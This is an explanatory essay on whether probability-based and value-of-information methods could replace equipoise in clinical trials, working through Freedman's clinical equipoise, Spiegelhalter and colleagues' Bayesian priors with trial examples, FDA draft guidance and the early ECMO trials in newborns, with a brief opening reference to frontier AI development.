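# Bayesian and value-of-information alternatives to equipoise in clinical trials and frontier AI development

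## What is equipoise, and why do some want to replace it?

Equipoise is genuine uncertainty about which of the treatments in a clinical trial is better. Since the 1970s, many ethicists have held that doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if this uncertainty exists. Some critics would replace this condition with probabilities. Researchers would write down how likely they think each possible effect of a treatment is, or calculate whether the knowledge still to be gained from a trial is worth the expected harm to participants. Some people make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, defending the development of increasingly capable systems partly as a way to learn how hard it is to make such systems reliably pursue their developers' intended aims.

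### Why assigning patients by chance needs a defence

When a patient takes a new drug and recovers, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers therefore divide patients into groups at random, give one group the new treatment and the other (the control group) the standard treatment or an inert placebo, and compare the results. Nardini (2014) explains in *The ethics of clinical trials* that if investigators chose the groups themselves, they might put healthier patients in one, and the comparison would then partly measure the patients' health. Many trials also keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment, which is called blinding.

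Joffe and Truog point out in *Equipoise and Randomization* that simpler studies may be enough to show a dramatic benefit. But most advances are small or moderate, and a small benefit is easy to confuse with luck.

The ethical trouble is that a doctor owes each patient the best available treatment, while a trial hands the choice to something like a coin toss. Some participants will get the treatment that turns out to be worse, and most of the people who profit from the knowledge will be later patients. Austin Bradford Hill, who helped design the earliest published randomised trial, wrote in 1963 that a doctor could accept random assignment only if he believed, in his state of ignorance, that the choice was a matter of indifference. (His own trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, rested on a different defence. There was too little of the drug for everyone, and Hill thought a lottery was a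 fair way to ration it.)

### Whose uncertainty?

The law professor Charles Fried brought the word "equipoise" into research ethics in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. As London (2020) explains in *Equipoise*, Fried started from the doctor's "unqualified fidelity" to the patient's health, so he focused on the individual doctor's uncertainty. The doctor weighs the harms and benefits of each treatment, discounting each harm and benefit by its probability. If treatment A comes out better than treatment B for a patient, that patient should get A. The doctor may assign treatment at random only if the two come out equal. Fried meant this to reconcile good science with personal care, with personal care taking priority when the two conflict.

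Two treatments rarely seem equally good. Doctors who have read the early studies usually favor one, and the people who run a trial often developed the new treatment and believe in it. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called Fried's kind of balance "theoretical equipoise" and thought it so fragile that a hunch could upset it. He also saw a practical problem, because a trial of two breast cancer treatments had recently collapsed after enrolling too few patients, and its investigators attributed much of the difficulty to doctors who were not in equipoise.

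London adds that Fried's rule has a stranger consequence. If there is already strong evidence that A and B are equally good, the rule permits a trial, although hardly anyone would learn anything from it. If the experts have split into two confident camps, a trial would be very useful, but the rule forbids it because nobody is personally uncertain.

Freedman's remedy was to look for uncertainty in the profession as a whole. *Clinical equipoise* exists when the expert community has no consensus about which treatment is better. He held that an ethical trial must start in clinical equipoise and be designed so that, if successful, it can reasonably be expected to settle the dispute. An investigator may clearly prefer B, and even want it for her own family, and still enrol patients, so long as she recognises that colleagues she considers competent prefer A. Freedman argued that medical knowledge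 is held by the profession collectively. Courts and licensing bodies judge doctors by what the profession knows, not by a doctor's private hunch.

London develops a further point in his favour. Forbidding the trial still leaves patients' treatment to chance. They will get A or B depending on where they live, what their insurance covers or who is on call that night, and nobody will learn which was better. This seems right where both treatments are in ordinary use. It has less force for a new drug available only in the trial, since without the trial everyone would receive the standard treatment.

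Doctors still learn Freedman's version. In the short teaching article *Evidence-based uncertainty*, Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira (2026) tell clinicians that their own preference for one treatment need not rule out a trial as long as the expert community remains reasonably uncertain.

### Evidence that tips before it convinces

Trials take months or years, and the results come in patient by patient. Results examined before the planned end are called *interim results*. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* that often only a *data monitoring committee* sees them in full. This independent group of experts advises whether the trial should go on. The doctors still enrolling patients usually know nothing about what the committee has seen.

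Halfway through a hypothetical trial of 800 people, 40 of the 200 patients on standard treatment A have died, against 30 of the 200 on new treatment B. If the treatments were equally effective, a gap at least this large would turn up about 19% of the time (a p-value of 0.19). By convention, a result is statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so the trial has not yet shown a difference. But a doctor who knew only this and had to choose a treatment for her own mother would still choose B.

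Freedman pointed out that the first pair of patients in a trial contributes exactly as much to the statistical conclusion as the last pair. An investigator who is uneasy about enrolling one more patient when the p-value is 0.06 should therefore have been uneasy almost from the start. Freedman also didn't think that keeping interim results secret helped. He compared a doctor who agrees not to look at them to one who never phones the laboratory for a patient's test results.

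His own answer was that clinical equipoise lasts until those who know the results believe that no open-minded clinician who saw them would still favour A. Joffe and Truog observe that trials routinely hide interim results, which nobody would need to do if clinical equipoise dealt with the problem. Investigators may endorse the idea, but they seem unwilling to rely on it in their own trials.

The evidence can tip towards B long before it would convince every open-minded clinician. Patients who join the trial in the meantime and are assigned A receive the treatment that is probably worse. London lists several questions that any account of equipoise has to answer, including when the uncertainty has gone, so that a trial may no longer start or continue. A yes-or-no concept is poorly suited to answering this because it doesn't distinguish a 60% chance that B is better from a 95% chance, or saving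 one life in a thousand from saving one in ten.

Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, is the textbook case, although the evidence built up across many trials instead of within one. In *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) pooled the results of 33 trials from 1959 to 1988, adding one trial at a time in chronological order. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds of dying were about a quarter lower on the drug, a statistically significant difference. The other 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients and mainly narrowed the margin of error.

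In *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (James Lind Library, 2009), Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers describe a companion study of review articles and textbook chapters. It found that more than half of the experts did not begin to recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific uses, until 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that the drugs worked. By Freedman's standard, clinical equipoise may well have held for most of that time.

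Boesen and Gluud (2024) dispute this account. In *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, they reanalysed the same history with a stricter method that corrects for repeated testing of the pooled data and for differences between trials. On their figures, the evidence became conclusive only in 1985, when the first of the two very large later trials was already under way. They also argue that nobody should have pooled the early trials, because some compared streptokinase with heparin and others with glucose, and there were doubts about how they had assigned patients. In their view, the large trials were therefore justified. They may well be right about the quality of the early work, but they disagree with Lau and colleagues about how much doubt was left, and asking whether there was equipoise gives neither side a way to quantify it.

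Some researchers have tried to put a number on the limit without giving up equipoise. *A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases* describes a British survey by Johnson and colleagues, who showed members of the public hypothetical trials and asked how lopsided collective opinion could be before they, as ethics committee members, would vote against the trial. Fewer than 3% would accept a trial beyond an 80 to 20 split, and the researchers proposed that split as the limit. The rule is usable, but it only counts how many experts favor each treatment, so it treats an 80 to 20 split over a trivial difference the same as one over a large difference in survival.

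Most people who run and approve trials do not seem to use a number to judge equipoise. For *What do we talk about when we talk about "equipoise"?* (2023), Dewar, Chevrier and colleagues interviewed 15 clinical researchers, 15 chairs of research ethics boards (the committees that approve studies) and 15 philosophers and bioethicists, nearly all in Canada and the United States. They sorted the answers into seven definitions, and two people could offer none. Freedman's was the most common, given by 11 of the philosophers and bioethicists but only three of the 30 people who run or approve trials. Others defined equipoise as a gap in the published evidence, a balance of risks and benefits, or the individual doctor's doubt.

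Even so, 35 of the 45 respondents found the concept helpful. When asked how they would check for equipoise, six of the board chairs said they would go by what the investigator told them, which means relying on the person who wants to run the trial. Some respondents would take a vote or a survey, but none of them said how much disagreement would be enough. The sample is small, and the researchers came mostly from stroke medicine and neighbouring fields, which had recently had a dispute about equipoise, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

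### Probabilities, and the price of learning

Two easily confused proposals address this problem. The first is that researchers state their uncertainty as probabilities. The second is that they weigh what they could still learn from the trial against the expected harm to participants in the meantime. A small example will introduce the terms needed for both.

Two colleagues live on the same street and drive to the same office. A new road has just opened. From the map, they think there is a 60% chance that it is faster than the old one, by 10 minutes on average, and a 40% chance that it is slower by the same amount. These probabilities, which they hold before anyone has driven the road, are their *prior distribution*, or prior. (In a trial the prior would cover many possible sizes of effect, where here there are only two.)

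One morning they set off together, one on each road, and the new road wins. Traffic varies, so one win proves little. Suppose the new road would win on eight mornings in ten if it really is faster, and on three in ten if it is slower. In 100 situations like theirs, the new road is faster in 60 and wins in 48 of those. It is slower in the other 40 and wins in 12 of those. The new road really is faster in 48 of the 60 wins, so they should now be 80% confident that it is faster. This updated figure is the *posterior distribution*, or posterior, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for getting from the prior to the posterior. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), likewise uses "prior" for the probability distribution before a study and "posterior" for the distribution after it.

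*Expected utility* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If only minutes matter, then before the test, taking the new road was worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 minutes a day. After the win, it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 minutes a day.

Without the test, both drivers would have taken the new road, each gaining an expected 2 minutes a day. With the test, there was a 60% chance that the new road would win, in which case they would take it and gain an expected 6 minutes. There was a 40% chance that it would lose, in which case their confidence in it would drop to 30% and they would stay on the old road and gain nothing. The expected gain with the test was therefore 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 minutes a day for each driver, 1.6 more than without it. This difference is the *value of information*, the expected gain from being able to decide after seeing the new evidence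 instead of now. On the morning of the test, however, one driver had to take the old road, which already looked worse, and so gave up an expected 2 minutes. The test was worth making because the two drivers could expect to recover that loss the next day, but it would not have been if the office were about to close.

In the imaginary trial above, someone who began by treating every size of effect as equally likely would now put the probability that B is better at about 91%. Someone who began with doubts about large effects would arrive at a lower figure. The p-value of 0.19 is not the probability that there is no real difference, though Joffe and Truog warn that people often mistake it for that. Stating a probability shows how strongly the evidence favors B, which the word "equipoise" cannot do. To decide whether the next patient may enter the trial, someone still has to choose how high that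 probability can go, and how large a benefit must be before it outweighs side effects and cost.

A person could keep equipoise and use probabilities to measure more precisely the doubt that Freedman cared about. A value-of-information rule departs further from equipoise. It could allow a trial to continue when every expert already prefers treatment B, if enough later patients stand to gain from a firmer answer. It could also rule out a trial of two treatments that seem equally good, if no likely result would change what doctors do.

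The idea behind it predates Freedman's paper. In 1979 the statistician Paul Meier wrote that most people would be "quite willing to forgo a modest expected gain" to learn something of value. Freedman quoted him, but called this and similar proposals counsels of desperation. He doubted that enough patients, especially very ill ones, would volunteer on such terms, or that their doctors would be willing to ask them. Part of this is a forecast about recruitment, which could turn out to be wrong. The rest is a moral objection that a doctor may not offer a patient a treatment the doctor judges to be worse, and it applies however large the estimated benefit to later patients.

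## How can a prior distribution take the place of equipoise?

Before a probability can replace equipoise, someone has to decide how large a benefit must be to matter and how sure a doctor must be before she stops randomising. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) sets out a method for both. (Laurence Freedman is a statistician, not the Benjamin Freedman who proposed clinical equipoise.) Doctors state a prior before the trial and update it as patients' results come in. At any point they can calculate the probability that the new treatment is worth using, and they may go on randomising as long as there is real doubt about whether it is.

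The three presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society, whose journal printed it with a long discussion by other statisticians and doctors. Most discussants praised it, but several disputed central parts of it.

### How large a benefit has to be

A doctor choosing between two treatments usually needs to know how much better one is than the other. If the new treatment is more toxic, less convenient or more expensive, a tiny gain in survival will not justify switching to it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore mark two points on the scale of possible effects. The old treatment is preferable below the lower point, and the new one is preferable above the upper point, which they call the minimal clinically worthwhile benefit. The *range of equivalence* lies between the two points, and a doctor who knew for certain that the effect fell there would still have no clear choice. For one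 drug combination in bowel cancer, they used a range from no reduction in the death rate to a 25% reduction.

Side effects alone can move the range during a trial, and so change the case for randomising. In 1979 Britain's Medical Research Council began testing misonidazole, a drug meant to strengthen radiotherapy. After about a year, doctors realised that it damaged nerves more often than they had thought, in the worst cases leaving patients with complete numbness or cramp in their limbs. They then decided that in head and neck cancer the drug would be worth using only if it raised the share of patients whose tumour was under control after two years from 25% to 40%. Sheila Gore, one of the discussants, worried that a treatment's supporters could also move the range in its favour, and suggested fixed reference limits for comparison.

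Joseph Kadane doubted that there should be a range at all. If it takes a 25% reduction in deaths to justify the bowel cancer drugs, a doctor should not use them for anything less. He has a point, at least about individual doctors. Three of the nine clinicians who gave ranges for a radiotherapy trial named a single number. But those three numbers were not all the same, and the improvement that the nine clinicians required ran from 5 to 20 percentage points. A range makes more sense for a profession whose members require different improvements.

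### Asking doctors before the trial

The nine clinicians were taking part in a trial of CHART (continuous hyperfractionated accelerated radiotherapy), which gives patients with head and neck cancer many small doses of radiation in quick succession. The trial's planners expected 45% of patients given standard radiotherapy to be alive and free of disease after two years. A questionnaire divided the possible differences in this figure between the two treatments into bands of five percentage points, from 10 points worse with CHART to 30 points better, and each clinician spread 100% probability across the bands.

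The answers varied widely. Clinician 6 gave some probability to every band, while clinician 5 put 60% in a single one. Clinicians 1 and 9 chose no bands in common. Spiegelhalter and colleagues averaged the nine answers band by band to get what they regarded as the opinion of a typical participant.

This typical clinician expected CHART to improve survival without disease by about 11 points and saw only an 8% chance that it was worse than standard treatment. That is far from an even balance between the two treatments. But the clinicians also wanted an improvement of 10 to 13 points, on average, before they would use CHART routinely. The pooled probability that the improvement would fall below that range was about 0.45, with 0.15 for within it and 0.40 for above it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues took this near balance as the ethical basis for randomising.

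The balance therefore depends on both what doctors require of a treatment and what they believe about it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues observe that doctors who join trials often expect about as much from the new treatment as they would require of it, but patients may require less. Based on the same pooled answers, someone who would accept CHART for a gain of 5 points should think it has roughly a three in four chance of being worth having.

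Stephen George, another discussant, objected to averaging the nine clinicians' answers. Clinician 1 was certain that the benefit would fall below the pooled range, and clinician 9 was more than 90% sure that it would lie above it. Neither seemed to have any reasonable uncertainty, so both might conclude that they should not enter patients. Only clinician 6 was individually close to balance. Lawrence Joseph and Stanley Shapiro pointed out that such disagreement is exactly what Benjamin Freedman meant by clinical equipoise. George's objection therefore raises the old question of whose uncertainty counts. Probabilities do not settle that question, but the nine separate answers show whether the average is balanced because the doctors are all uncertain or because confident doctors disagree.

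The prior also bears on Freedman's other condition, that a trial should be likely to settle the dispute. The planners of the CHART trial expected 218 patients to relapse or die, which would give a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the true improvement was 15 points. But the clinicians were not sure the improvement was that large, and when averaged over their prior, the chance of a significant result in CHART's favour was only about 60%. The data monitoring committee later extended the trial to an expected 327 relapses or deaths, without relying on the interim results.

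### Asking about one patient at a time

A trial may be reasonable in general but wrong for a particular patient. This is common in surgery, where one fracture may plainly need an operation and another may not. *A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases* therefore applies the same kind of questionnaire to individual patients, using a British trial that compared surgical and non-surgical treatment of broken heel bones.

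The researchers recruited 12 surgeons at nine hospitals and showed them patients' X-rays and scans on a secure website. For each patient, a surgeon spread 100% over seven possible results of operating, from "much worse" to "much better". In a pilot study, nobody needed more than five minutes per patient.

The researchers fitted a curve called a beta distribution to each answer. It has two parameters: a larger alpha moves the curve towards good outcomes, a larger beta moves it towards bad ones, and the curve narrows as their sum grows. After pooling the surgeons' curves, they calculated three numbers that add up to 1:

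- belief that surgery will help = (alpha − 1) / (alpha + beta − 1)
- disbelief = (beta − 1) / (alpha + beta − 1)
- uncertainty = 1 / (alpha + beta − 1)

If alpha and beta are both 1, the curve is flat and the uncertainty is total. For one patient, the pooled alpha and beta were 1.87 and 1.97, which gives a belief of 0.31, a disbelief of 0.34 and an uncertainty of 0.35. All the surgeons expected another patient to do badly after an operation, and for that patient disbelief was 0.78 and uncertainty only 0.04.

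The researchers tried two limits for deciding who could enter the trial. One was the 80 to 20 split from the earlier survey of the public. The other required the pooled average to lie between 0.4 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 (much worse) to 1 (much better). For the 80 to 20 rule, they talked to the surgeons and then set the balance point between "no difference" and "a bit better", because surgery was an active intervention for a condition that required treatment. This works much like a range of equivalence.

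They also allowed for the small number of surgeons by recalculating the result for every panel they could form from the same people, counting some more than once and leaving others out. A patient could enter only if very few of these panels fell outside the limit. Of four example patients, two could enter under either rule, and the one with a disbelief of 0.78 could enter under neither. The fourth, whom the surgeons thought an operation would probably help, could enter under the rule based on the average but not under the 80 to 20 rule. The surgeons' opinions were the same in both cases, so the choice of limit decided the matter, and the researchers offered the second rule partly to start a debate about what the limit should be. (None of this affected anyone's care, because the researchers asked for permission to use the data at least six weeks into treatment.)

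The method of pooling matters too. The researchers multiplied the surgeons' curves together, whereas Spiegelhalter and colleagues averaged the clinicians' answers. Multiplication keeps only the outcomes that everyone considers possible. Multiplying the CHART answers directly would leave nothing, because there was no outcome that both clinician 1 and clinician 9 considered possible. The researchers advise against using their framework where experts hold totally opposed views, since the pooled opinion would not represent any expert's view. But a profession split into two confident camps is one of the situations that clinical equipoise was meant to cover.

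### Updating the prior: the neutron therapy trial

Once results come in, the doctors have to combine them with the prior. Spiegelhalter and colleagues do this for a Medical Research Council trial that compared high-energy neutrons with conventional photon radiotherapy for pelvic cancers.

They measure the effect by dividing the *hazard* (the rate at which patients are dying) on the old treatment by the hazard on the new one and taking the natural logarithm. Zero means no difference, and a positive number means fewer patients are dying on the new treatment.

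The prior is a bell-shaped normal curve. Its centre is the effect the doctors expect, and its width shows how unsure they are. The convenient step is to express that width as a number of imaginary deaths, n0. A prior worth n0 deaths carries as much information as a trial in which n0 patients have died, and on this scale its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 2/√n0. Suppose that m patients then die in the real trial. The centre of the posterior is

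posterior mean = (n0 × prior mean + m × observed effect) / (n0 + m)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate from the data. The weights are n0, the number of deaths that would give as much information as the prior, and m, the number of deaths in the data. The posterior therefore contains as much information as n0 + m deaths would give, so it is narrower than the prior.

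In March 1988, before anyone had disclosed results from the trial, interviewers questioned ten clinicians and physicists who knew about neutron therapy. On average, these experts would recommend it routinely only if it raised one-year survival from 50% to 61.5%. That corresponds to a hazard ratio of 1.43, so the range of equivalence ran from 0 to 0.355 on the logarithmic scale. Their pooled opinion was that neutrons had a 26% chance of exceeding that range and a 28% chance of being worse than photons. A normal curve with a mean of 0.169 and an n0 of 48 fits these figures, which is equivalent to having already observed 48 deaths, 26 on photons and 22 on neutrons.

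In January 1990 the Council set up a committee to review the results from 151 patients, of whom 90 had received neutrons and 61 photons. Fifty-nine patients had died, and the death rate on photons was only about two thirds of the rate on neutrons, an observed effect of −0.416. The updated estimate is

(48 × 0.169 + 59 × −0.416) / (48 + 59) = (8.1 − 24.5) / 107 = −0.154

The standard deviation is now 2/√107, or 0.193. The smallest worthwhile benefit, 0.355, is 0.509 (about 2.6 standard deviations) above the new mean. The probability of a benefit at least that large is 0.004.

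| Effect of neutron therapy | Experts' prior | Trial data alone | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than photons | 0.28 | 0.945 | 0.79 |
| Within the range of equivalence | 0.46 | 0.054 | 0.21 |
| Large enough to be worth using | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

A conventional test would not have shown a difference at this stage, because the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.40 to 1.10) included 1. The posterior almost rules out the only result that would have led the experts to use neutrons, though it does not prove that neutrons were worse. The committee ratified the principal investigator's decision to stop enrolling patients, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues conclude that their analysis supports the decision.

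Peter Armitage questioned stopping in such cases. He saw no ethical problem in continuing while it remained unclear whether one treatment was superior or the two were roughly equivalent, and he thought it would often be important to resolve that uncertainty. In the neutron trial, though, the case for stopping seems stronger than Armitage allowed, because the next patient given neutrons had a 79% chance of receiving the worse treatment and there was almost no chance that a better estimate would bring neutrons into use.

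The conclusion also holds up reasonably well if the inputs change. Gore reported that one argument for stopping was that neutrons were unlikely to be preferable even if a benefit of 0.15 would have been enough. On the experts' prior, the formula puts the probability of that much benefit at about 6%, which is low but less decisive than 0.4%. Joel Greenhouse and Larry Wasserman replaced half of the prior's weight with any other distribution at all, and found that the probability of a worthwhile benefit stayed small. A prior built from earlier randomised trials, at different doses, was far more hostile to neutrons than the experts had been. With a mean of −0.569 and an n0 of 138, it left practically no chance of any benefit. (Several discussants were disturbed that the experts' hopes differed so much from the existing evidence, which raises the separate question of who should supply a prior.)

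### Convincing a sceptic and an enthusiast

A trial that stops as soon as its organisers are convinced may not change what other doctors do. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore recommend analysing the results with several priors, including two that represent the beliefs of hypothetical people.

The *sceptical prior* has a mean of zero and gives large effects little probability. It builds on the "cautious reasonable sceptic" of an earlier reanalysis of a trial in newborns. Spiegelhalter and colleagues decide how sceptical to make it by assuming that a trial's planners were too hopeful. The planners choose a target effect and enrol enough patients to have a good chance of detecting it. The prior gives the true effect only a 5% chance of being larger than that target.

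This is enough to work out what the sceptic's prior is worth. Suppose that the trial will end after n deaths. Its estimate of the effect will then have a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 2/√n. For a significant result at the usual 5% level, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 90% of trials to clear that bar, the true effect has to be another 1.28 standard errors further out. The target is therefore 3.24 × 2/√n. In a normal distribution centred on zero, only 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so for the sceptic the same target is 1.645 × 2/√n0. Setting the two equal gives

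n0/n = (1.645 / 3.24)² = 0.257

The sceptic reasons like someone who has already seen about a quarter of the trial and found no difference. The *enthusiastic prior* has the same width but is centred on the planners' target, so the enthusiast gives only a 5% chance that the new treatment does no good.

If the results suggest that the new treatment works, the committee should ask whether they would convince the sceptic. If they suggest little or no effect, it should ask whether they would convince the enthusiast. Early results can mislead in either direction by chance, so the committee consults whichever imaginary person would resist the conclusion that the data currently favour. The sceptic is also a more definite version of Benjamin Freedman's open-minded clinician, whose agreement marks the end of clinical equipoise. Little disagreement remains once even a reasonable doubter accepts that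 the new treatment is better by a worthwhile margin.

The misonidazole trial illustrates the enthusiast's role. By September 1981, doctors had recorded 108 cases of a head or neck tumour no longer being under control, and patients on the drug were doing slightly worse than the others. An enthusiast who had expected a large benefit would by then have given only a 1.6% chance that the benefit was large enough to justify the nerve damage the drug caused. The Medical Research Council stopped the trial at that point, although it had not used Bayesian methods.

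The bowel cancer trial is harder to judge. It tested levamisole with the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil in patients after surgery. After 192 deaths in the two groups compared, the death rate in the control group was about one and a half times the rate on the combination. On the data alone, there was a 78% chance that the benefit was worthwhile. For a sceptic whose prior carried as much weight as data from 120 deaths, the chance was 35%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues argued that the investigators, who had stopped the trial early, might have continued it, and noted that European doctors had not adopted the treatment and were still running trials of it.

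Joseph Pater thought that this missed the context. The investigators had started the trial as a sceptical check on an earlier study with promising results, so in his view the trial's findings deserved additional credit. That seems fair, but the effect in the earlier study was smaller, and adding its data lowers the sceptic's probability of a worthwhile benefit from 35% to 22%. With the data from both studies, however, the sceptic is more than 99% sure that the combination reduces deaths, and patients in the control group could reasonably ask why that wasn't enough.

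John Whitehead raised a more basic objection, that the sceptic's beliefs are "the hypothetical beliefs of hypothetical individuals". He suspected that their real purpose was to delay stopping. If a committee starts with a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally likely, and stops whenever the posterior probability on either side of zero falls below 2.5%, it is in effect running a conventional significance test at every meeting. With five evenly spaced meetings, it would find a difference about 14% of the time when the treatment has no effect, instead of 5%. A sceptical prior with the weight of 27% of the planned trial brings the rate back to 5%. That weight is very close to the 25.7% derived from the planners' optimism.

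The objection matters for ethics as well as statistics because equipoise was supposed to describe the honest uncertainty of real doctors. If nobody holds the sceptic's doubts, those doubts are no evidence that the doctor enrolling the next patient is uncertain. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reply that such doubts are realistic in fields where most new treatments fail, but that so much caution could be unattractive in a field where most worked.

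Peter Fayers supplied some evidence for priors centred near zero benefit. In a trial of more aggressive surgery for stomach cancer, 26 surgeons at first supported plans to look for an improvement in five-year survival from 20% to 33%. Seven years later, having seen no survival results, they expected a gain of only 8 percentage points. Fayers wondered whether cancer trials should use priors centred near zero whatever the doctors hope.

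The formula also has a practical weakness. Doubling the target effect cuts n0 to a quarter, so planners who set an unrealistically high target face a weaker sceptical prior than those who choose a modest, sensible target. Joseph and Shapiro feared that the formula might penalise people who plan their trials well.

### The missing values

Spiegelhalter and colleagues accept that, in principle, expected utility should determine whether a committee stops at 2.5% rather than 1% or 10%, with a value attached to each possible consequence of stopping or continuing. They leave utilities out because doctors are free to ignore a published result, so nobody can model how many patients will benefit from a "conclusive" one, and because any values would be speculative. They instead use "the conventional bench-marks such as 2.5% and 5%", which they would tighten informally when a trial has wide implications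 for health care.

A threshold still implies values, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a doctor must choose once and for all between two treatments, and a wrong switch and a wrong refusal to switch each do a fixed amount of harm. Waiting until she is 97.5% sure before switching makes sense if a wrong switch is 39 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, since 0.025 × 39 = 0.975. That ratio might be right for a toxic drug with a good alternative, but it is hard to believe for a cheap and harmless drug that treats an otherwise fatal disease.

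Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, called the omission of utilities serious, because people run clinical trials to reach decisions. He suspected that stopping a trial at a small probability was either incoherent or implied a crude set of values in which an outcome counts as 0 or 1. In the neutron trial, for instance, using the probability of exceeding 0.355 gives a benefit just above that threshold the same value as one three times as large. Lindley recalled that about 25 years earlier an audience had told him it was unrealistic to express beliefs as probabilities. He thought Spiegelhalter and colleagues had proved that audience wrong but were making the same mistake about utilities.

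Spiegelhalter and colleagues held that the decision to continue a trial should rest on the current evidence, and regarded predictions about the rest of the trial as secondary. Bruce Turnbull found this odd, since everyone agrees that the consequences of running a trial are crucial at its start. Christopher Jennison would instead have asked at each interim analysis whether the better chance of reaching the right conclusion justified the expense or ethical burden of continuing.

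Gore gives the example of a trial that begins with a 25% chance that the new treatment is clearly better, a 25% chance that it is clearly worse and a 50% chance that the difference lies within the range of equivalence. Halfway through, these chances are 50%, 20% and 30%. No usual threshold would stop the trial, yet a patient who knew these figures might well not want an even chance of getting the old treatment. Gore proposed letting patients and their doctors choose among randomisation odds of 2 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 2.

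### What the American regulator accepts

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance covers how a company shows that a drug is safe and effective, not when doctors may randomise patients, but it deals with the same two choices. The usual Bayesian criterion for success is Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial and c is the required probability.

The draft describes several ways to set these numbers. A company can choose c so that a drug with no effect would succeed at most 2.5% of the time, much as in a conventional trial. If the prior accurately summarizes the existing evidence, the company can instead read the posterior directly as the probability that the drug works. A 98% probability then means a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, which may or may not be acceptable for the disease concerned. The company can also compare the harm of approving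 a useless drug with the harm of rejecting a good one, and choose the criterion with the smallest expected loss. This last option uses the utilities that Spiegelhalter and colleagues left out.

In the draft, the FDA notes that sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development, but suggests that they could suit a drug whose close relatives have repeatedly failed, or one unlikely to offer more than a small improvement. It also mentions enthusiastic priors as a way to avoid giving up on a drug too early.

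Most advice on priors is about borrowing evidence from earlier studies. Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a recurring bowel infection, won approval in 2022 after a trial whose main analysis included data from a previous, smaller one. But a prior can be too strong. If a company used adult results at full weight as the prior for a trial in children, the adult data could decide the outcome regardless of how the children responded. The FDA therefore wants companies to explain how much influence a prior has, for example by stating the number of patients it is equivalent to, which is the same idea as n0. Companies should also simulate what would happen if the prior were wrong, and they must show that they did not pick only the favourable studies.

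In the 1994 discussion, Susan Ellenberg, who worked at the FDA, predicted intense negotiations between companies and regulators over the size of the sceptic's handicap. The draft now tells companies to allow time to agree on a prior with the agency. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, likewise warns companies that although Bayesian methods are allowed, they will have to justify their priors and success criteria, and examine in advance how the design is likely to perform.

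The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) is the agency's final advice for devices. The FDA wrote the version for drugs to fulfil a commitment it made to the industry when Congress last renewed the fees that companies pay for drug reviews. It marked that version "not for implementation" and invited comments. In June, *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), from the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still described it as a draft.

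## What did the ECMO trials in newborns show about stating priors?

The "cautious reasonable sceptic" that Spiegelhalter and colleagues expressed as a formula first appeared in a debate about how to treat newborns whose lungs had failed. American doctors began using a new machine, ECMO, on these babies in the 1970s. In the 1980s, statisticians disagreed sharply over whether doctors should still randomly assign such babies to the older treatment, and several of them stated their beliefs as numbers.

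The babies had persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which too little blood flows through the lungs to pick up oxygen. Many are full-term and otherwise healthy, so those who survive the first days usually do well. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, put the death rate in severe cases at 80% or more under standard care, which meant intensive ventilation. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, uses a simplified heart-lung machine that draws blood from a vein, oxygenates it across a membrane, warms it and returns it to an artery. By 1985 several hospitals had reported that at least 80% of the babies they treated with ECMO survived.

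None of these hospitals had treated a comparison group at the same time. They relied on their past experience of how many such babies died, and did not publish the supporting data. Doctors also feared that ECMO caused bleeding in the brain, which could leave a survivor severely disabled. A 1970s trial of ECMO in adults had found no improvement in survival.

### Three trials

Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan already believed that ECMO worked. According to Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, they expected most babies given standard care in a trial to die, but thought that only a randomised trial would persuade other doctors. They chose a "play the winner" design, a form of response-adaptive randomisation. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The researchers draw a ball to choose a baby's treatment,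 then return the ball to the urn. They add another ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or one for the other treatment if the baby dies.

The first baby was assigned to ECMO and lived. The second had a one in three chance of standard care, received it and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for standard care, and each further survivor raised the chance that the next baby would get ECMO. The next eight babies all received ECMO and lived, as did two more whom the doctors treated after reaching their target of ten. The only baby on standard care had also been the sickest in the trial. Ware and a colleague objected that one baby on standard care was too few for a comparison, and that this design would pick ECMO half the time even if the two treatments were equally good.

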